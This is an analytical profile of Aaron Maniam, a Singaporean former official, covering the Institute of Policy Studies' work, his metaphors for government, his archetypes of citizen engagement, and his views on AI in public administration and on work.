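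The institute's autonomy lies mainly in how it governs itself, and it still works closely with the state. Its founding patron is Goh Chok Tong, a former prime minister. In February 2026 it convened four closed-door discussions with small and medium-sized businesses to gather recommendations for government economic committees. In May it held a youth forum with the Ministry of Law, where Prime Minister Lawrence Wong spoke. These connections give its researchers direct access to ministers, but they may also make it harder for the institute to criticise policy bluntly, although the announcement promised "rigorous, independent policy research".

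Much of its work is finding out what residents think and testing policies on a small scale. The Institute of Policy Studies' *IPS Update Issue May 2026* (2026) describes the start of Singapore's first participatory budgeting process, in which people in the Spottiswoode Park neighbourhood will decide how to spend $200,000 on local improvements. More than 180 residents came to the launch. They can propose ideas, and the feasible ones will go to a community vote. The same month, the institute's researchers published a study of food aid based on a survey of 52 providers and interviews with 25 people. They found gaps in operations, funding and partnerships, and called for better ways to identify the households most in need.

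One project comes close to Maniam's own field. The institute ran four workshops on AI and the creative industry with REACH, the government's public feedback unit. By the last one, on 15 August, 51 participants had spent 29 days developing 17 proposals, according to the Institute of Policy Studies' *IPS Update Issue August 2026* (2026). The proposals included labels for content, a collective licence, public education and targeted funding. Tan Kiat How, a Senior Minister of State at the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, attended and gave the participants feedback. Maniam had been Deputy Secretary at that ministry when it was called the Ministry of Communications and Information, but there is no sign that he organised the workshops.

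## His arguments about government, technology and AI

Maniam has published under his own name since he left the communications ministry, so his views are much easier to identify than when he was an official. Much of his writing is about problems that governments have before they buy any technology, such as how officials see their jobs and whether they want to hear from citizens at all.

### Metaphors for government

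In *Beyond Control Towers, Vending Machines, Networks and Platforms* (2024), Maniam argued that how officials picture government affects what they do. New Zealand's Public Service Commission commissioned the article for a special issue of the journal Policy Quarterly. He discussed four modern images of government. A childcare subsidy, which is not his example, shows how they differ.

Officials who see government as a control tower think it has all the information it needs and should direct everyone else's movements. They would use their own records to decide which families get the subsidy and how much, and would see no reason to ask parents anything. The political scientist Donald Kettl compared government to a vending machine, which gives citizens a choice as long as they pay their taxes. Under this model, parents could pick from a list of approved nurseries but not change the list.

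Two newer images of government are more open. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international relations, described government as a network. The ministry, the tax office and the nurseries would share information, and parents would apply only once. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, proposed government as a platform. The state would run a common payment system, and companies or charities could build their own childcare services on top of it.

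Maniam preferred networks and platforms to the older images because they show how much agencies depend on one another. But he thought both were too static. A government can replace an old platform with a new one, but in a pandemic or a financial crisis it has to change while running. In both images, the government also remains dominant, so parents use the subsidy without helping to shape it. The links are mostly transactions, with money and data passing between the ministry and the nursery, and they leave out what the two owe each other or the children.

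He considered several replacements. A bazaar is lively but too disorderly. Sculpture appeals because the artist improves the work by removing material, which governments find difficult, but a finished statue is hard to change. Families have moral ties, but these are closer than the ties between most citizens, and some families are abusive.

He settled on a "moral ecology", a living system to which many different people and organisations contribute. He added "moral" because people in a society, unlike predators and prey in nature, have duties to one another. In practice, parents and nursery staff would help to design the subsidy from the start. Officials would explain it at every stage, adjust it as they saw how families responded, and be ready to end it. A senior leader in Singapore once said that every policy should have a sell-by date, and Maniam thought that if everyone expected policies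 to expire, ending one would no longer look like criticism of whoever wrote it.

This is sensible advice, but little of it depends on the metaphor. Design thinking and complexity science already teach officials to consult early and keep adjusting, as he acknowledged, and he offered no evidence that picturing an ecology rather than a platform changes how officials behave. The image also obscures who is responsible for funding the childcare and answering to voters when the money runs out, since nobody runs a forest. Parents deciding whether to go back to work may also prefer a subsidy that stays the same for five years to one that keeps changing. Maniam conceded some of this. He expected tension between efficient agencies and untidy ecosystems, and called his metaphor an approximation that might need updating.

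### The skills officials need

Maniam's other publication of 2024 was "Policy Skills for the 21st Century: A Reflection on Public Sector Capabilities", a chapter in *Peter Ho's Menagerie*. World Scientific published the book in honour of Ho's 70th birthday. Other contributors included Dave Snowden, who devised the Cynefin framework, and the astronomer Martin Rees.

In the metaphors article, Maniam named the skills he wanted governments to teach or recruit, and gave his reasons:

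- Systems thinking, design thinking and complexity science help officials to experiment and to learn from a policy's unintended effects.
- Futures thinking and scenario planning belong in the same training. Singapore already teaches them to civil servants it is preparing for leadership.
- Engineers, economists and lawyers remain essential for technical problems, such as managing digital systems or responding to climate change.
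- Historians, philosophers, ecologists and biologists understand how people depend on one another and on the natural world.
- Generalists can connect these disciplines, because the hardest problems are both technical and human, or "high tech and high touch".

He wanted citizens, businesses and civil society leaders to learn some of the same skills, since they would play a larger part in governing. Schools would have to start teaching these skills to much younger students.

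Maniam expected critics to call generalists shallow, and replied that a generalist's job is to keep the whole system in mind. That is a fair answer, but he spent years in a corps of generalists himself, and he did not explain how a government could tell good generalists from shallow ones.

In Apolitical's *Navigating AI in government*, an interview probably from 2024, Maniam said that technology contracts should not tie governments to one technology for years, and should let both sides make changes as it develops. He also favoured small, modular projects, because very large ones are out of date before they are finished. A supplier can use a flexible contract to charge more or deliver less, so these contracts suit only a government that already has the well-informed buyers his doctoral research recommended.

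### Willing and unwilling participants

A moral ecology needs officials and citizens who want to work together, and in a 2025 essay Maniam asked why they often don't. The essay appeared in Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues' *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (2025), a Canadian series meant to lay the groundwork for involving the public in governing AI. ETHOS published another version, *Varieties of Engagement in Government Citizen Interactions* (2025), in Singapore that April.

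Political scientists often explain a public consultation's success by how its organisers structured and supported it. Maniam objected that this leaves out consultations that never took place because nobody approved them. He looked instead at individuals' motives, and sorted projects by how willing the officials and the stakeholders (citizens, community groups and businesses) each were. Willingness is a matter of degree, but he described four archetypes for simplicity.

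| Archetype | Officials | Stakeholders | Usual result | What technology can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Willing | Willing | Real discussion, with learning on both sides | Share information in advance; translate, transcribe and summarise |
| II | Unwilling | Willing | A grassroots movement without official backing | Show officials what has worked abroad; let them try a simulation |
| III | Willing | Unwilling | Staged town halls with prepared questions | Offer cheap and easy ways to take part |
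| IV | Unwilling | Unwilling | Projects that end early or never begin | Help scattered enthusiasts to find each other |

Officials may worry about the cost of citizen participation, or fear that citizens will expect the government to accept every recommendation. One Singaporean politician told Maniam he was "once bitten, twice shy" after participants' demands kept growing. Citizens may be apathetic, or may suspect that officials have already made the decision. In a 2023 survey cited in the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, fewer than one person in three thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation.

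Maniam used game theory to explain why reluctance lasts. When neither side knows what the other wants, each may find it safest to assume the worst. Both then stay away, which is a Nash equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

He gave no payoffs, but simple ones can illustrate the idea. Suppose each side loses *c* by taking part, and gains *b* only if the other side takes part too. If a side thinks the other will take part with probability *p*, its expected net gain is *pb* − *c*, so it should take part when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, *p* must be greater than 40%.

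In this version, mutual participation is also an equilibrium as long as the benefit exceeds the cost, so the two sides can escape if they trust each other enough. Maniam's remedies fit this version well, because regular meetings and firm commitments raise *p* and cheap online trials lower *c*. These remedies do much less for an official who believes that government should be a control tower, since that official may know that citizens are willing and still not want to share the decision.

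Maniam may also have been too quick to set institutions aside. Elsewhere in the series by Barry and colleagues, Claudia Chwalisz, who runs DemocracyNext, described how the Paris Citizens' Assembly drafted a bill on homelessness that the city council adopted in July 2024. The council had written the assembly's role into its rules in 2021, which made its work hard to ignore. Some city departments were sceptical at first, but the quality of the citizens' work has begun to change how they operate, so at least some of the willingness came after the rules.

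Willingness is not always enough, either. Micah Sifry's essay in the series covers We the People, the Obama White House's petition website. The public created more than 7,800 petitions in the site's first week. Staff struggled to reply promptly even to those with enough signatures, and the White House raised the threshold to 25,000.

### Technology in public consultation

Maniam did not expect technology alone to make people willing to work differently. He cited Conway's Law, the computer scientist Melvin Conway's observation that organisations design systems that copy their own lines of communication. A hierarchical ministry may become more hierarchical when it goes digital, and people can be as deferential to a politician on Zoom as they are in person.

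His best example of a useful tool is Singapore's FGD Assist, which transcribes focus group discussions. Agencies could move their note-takers to other tasks, and participants said they felt more comfortable with a machine's neutral record than with one that another person had processed. He also thought AI could translate in real time, mediate between people who disagree and find consensus in huge volumes of comments.

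The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* is more cautious. It warns that people's choices shape an AI system at every stage, starting with the training data, and that opaque tools could silence disagreement. The danger is fairly small with a transcript, which participants can check against what they remember saying. It is much greater with a summary of thousands of comments, because few people would notice if a minority view were missing.

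Maniam had less evidence that technology can win over reluctant people. He suggested that role play might persuade sceptical officials, citing an experiment in southern Chile in which people in six cities played advisers who had to agree on measures against air pollution. But the experiment was about residents' views, so it is weak evidence about officials. For reluctant citizens, he cited 16 online town halls in Germany. Each politician held two and, at one chosen at random, actively made the case for democracy. Maniam described this design but did not say whether it changed anyone's mind.

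### The state and the community

Maniam had described a similar trap in January 2025 at Singapore Perspectives, the annual conference of the Institute of Policy Studies, which he later joined. Kaur (2025), in *Singapore Perspectives 2025*, reported that he placed communities on a scale from "constitutive" (open to people who differ) to "exclusivist" (closed to anyone outside a fixed ethnicity, religion or culture), and states on a scale from "enabling" to "constrictive". An enabling state works with others as a partner, while a constrictive one withholds information and relies on rules and enforcement.

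In this scheme, a constrictive state can keep an exclusivist community's chauvinism in check, while an enabling state may end up reinforcing it. Maniam's ideal was an enabling state with open communities. He warned that suspicion could destroy it, because a state that assumes its communities are exclusivist will tighten its control, and communities may close ranks to protect themselves.

Cherian George, a professor of communication at Hong Kong Baptist University, was blunter about Singapore. He told the same panel that shutting contrarian views out of the mainstream media makes people think they need the state to protect them from each other. This makes them trust their fellow citizens less, he argued, though they may trust the state more. Maniam praised the government for setting up an office for partnerships with the public, and in Kaur's account he did not call any current Singaporean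 policy constrictive. When someone asked about removing racial categories from identity cards, he said the labels were imperfect but that nobody had intended them to describe a whole person.

The third panellist, the economist Joanne Yoong, warned that rigid frameworks soon go out of date and can lock people into bad positions. She was talking about Singapore's national narratives, but her warning applies equally to neat grids like Maniam's.

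### Views on AI

In his fullest statement on AI, published in *AI*, Maniam (2023) wrote that governments have three jobs: to encourage useful applications, regulate harmful ones and use the technology well themselves. Each job needs different people, whose advice will often conflict, so leaders have to manage the trade-offs. He later told Apolitical that governments understand their role as regulators best and are still relatively weak as users.

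In that interview, he said generative AI was good at pulling together existing material and at editing, but unsuited to judgement or setting priorities. He said officials should hand over routine work and spend the time they save on decisions. He was describing the models of the time, and newer ones are much better at evaluating evidence and comparing options. Accountability is a more lasting reason to keep officials in charge. A parent who loses a childcare subsidy needs someone who can explain the decision and has the authority to correct it.

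The most useful part of the 2023 essay is its warning that governments may adopt AI without changing much. A government may install a chatbot to answer common questions when it could use the records it already holds to make those questions unnecessary. For the childcare subsidy, a chatbot would explain how to apply, while a redesigned service would identify the families who qualify and pay them automatically. Automatic payment can also do more damage when the records are wrong, a risk the essay does not discuss.

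Maniam rejected the view that AI will inevitably replace people in their jobs, because it assumes that people don't improve while the technology does. He wrote that one lesson of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was that AI alone was highly unlikely to beat people and AI working together. The match could not show this, because Lee played without AI. Even if people keep learning, AI could still replace them if it improves faster than they do.

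He said more about the people who lose out from AI in *AI and the Future of Governance*, an interview for Deloitte's think tank, the Center for the Edge. He wanted governments to support workers while they learned new skills, and to redistribute some of the gains. If AI did replace people, he expected those in low-paid jobs to suffer most. But he had written in his own essay that AI was taking over fact-finding, synthesis and drafting, which many well-paid office workers do. He also hoped AI would "augment" workers, making them more capable instead of redundant, but did not explain why an employer would choose this when replacing them was cheaper.

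Maniam has said little in public about catastrophic risk from AI, or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The 2023 essay mentions existential risk once, as an extreme form of the belief that machines will replace humans. His reply, that humans can learn too, mainly answers fears about work and does not cover AI systems that escape their operators' control or help someone build a weapon. He linked business leaders' calls for a moratorium on AI development to the threat it posed to their commercial models. In the Apolitical interview, he advised officials to imagine the best and plan for the worst, but did not say what the worst might be. This is a surprising gap for a think tank's Senior Fellow for Advanced AI, though he may discuss such risks in private.

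### Broadcasting and press commentary

Maniam's two television documentaries about work were an episode of *The Big Questions* in 2018 and *Work Is a 4-Letter Word* in 2019. The University of Oxford also lists a 2026 documentary for CNA Insider, *Raising Expectations*.

He contributed to the BBC radio episode *Rethink...the civil service* (BBC Sounds, 5 June 2025), a discussion of whether a bureaucracy that took shape in the 19th century is still fit for purpose. The other guests included Gus O'Donnell, a former British Cabinet Secretary, and Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States.

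In 2026 Maniam spoke to the New Zealand Herald about Singapore's economic success, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *New Zealand* news page. The article was about whether New Zealand could become the "Singapore of the South Pacific", and what public service cuts had to do with it. The government was planning to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs. Global Government Forum's *New Zealand government announces plan to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs* reported that Christopher Luxon, then prime minister, had named Singapore as a country that was better at applying AI in government. Maniam's doctoral research suggests a problem with using Singapore as a model for such cuts, because New Zealand may have to rely even more on technology suppliers if it loses officials who understand the technology.
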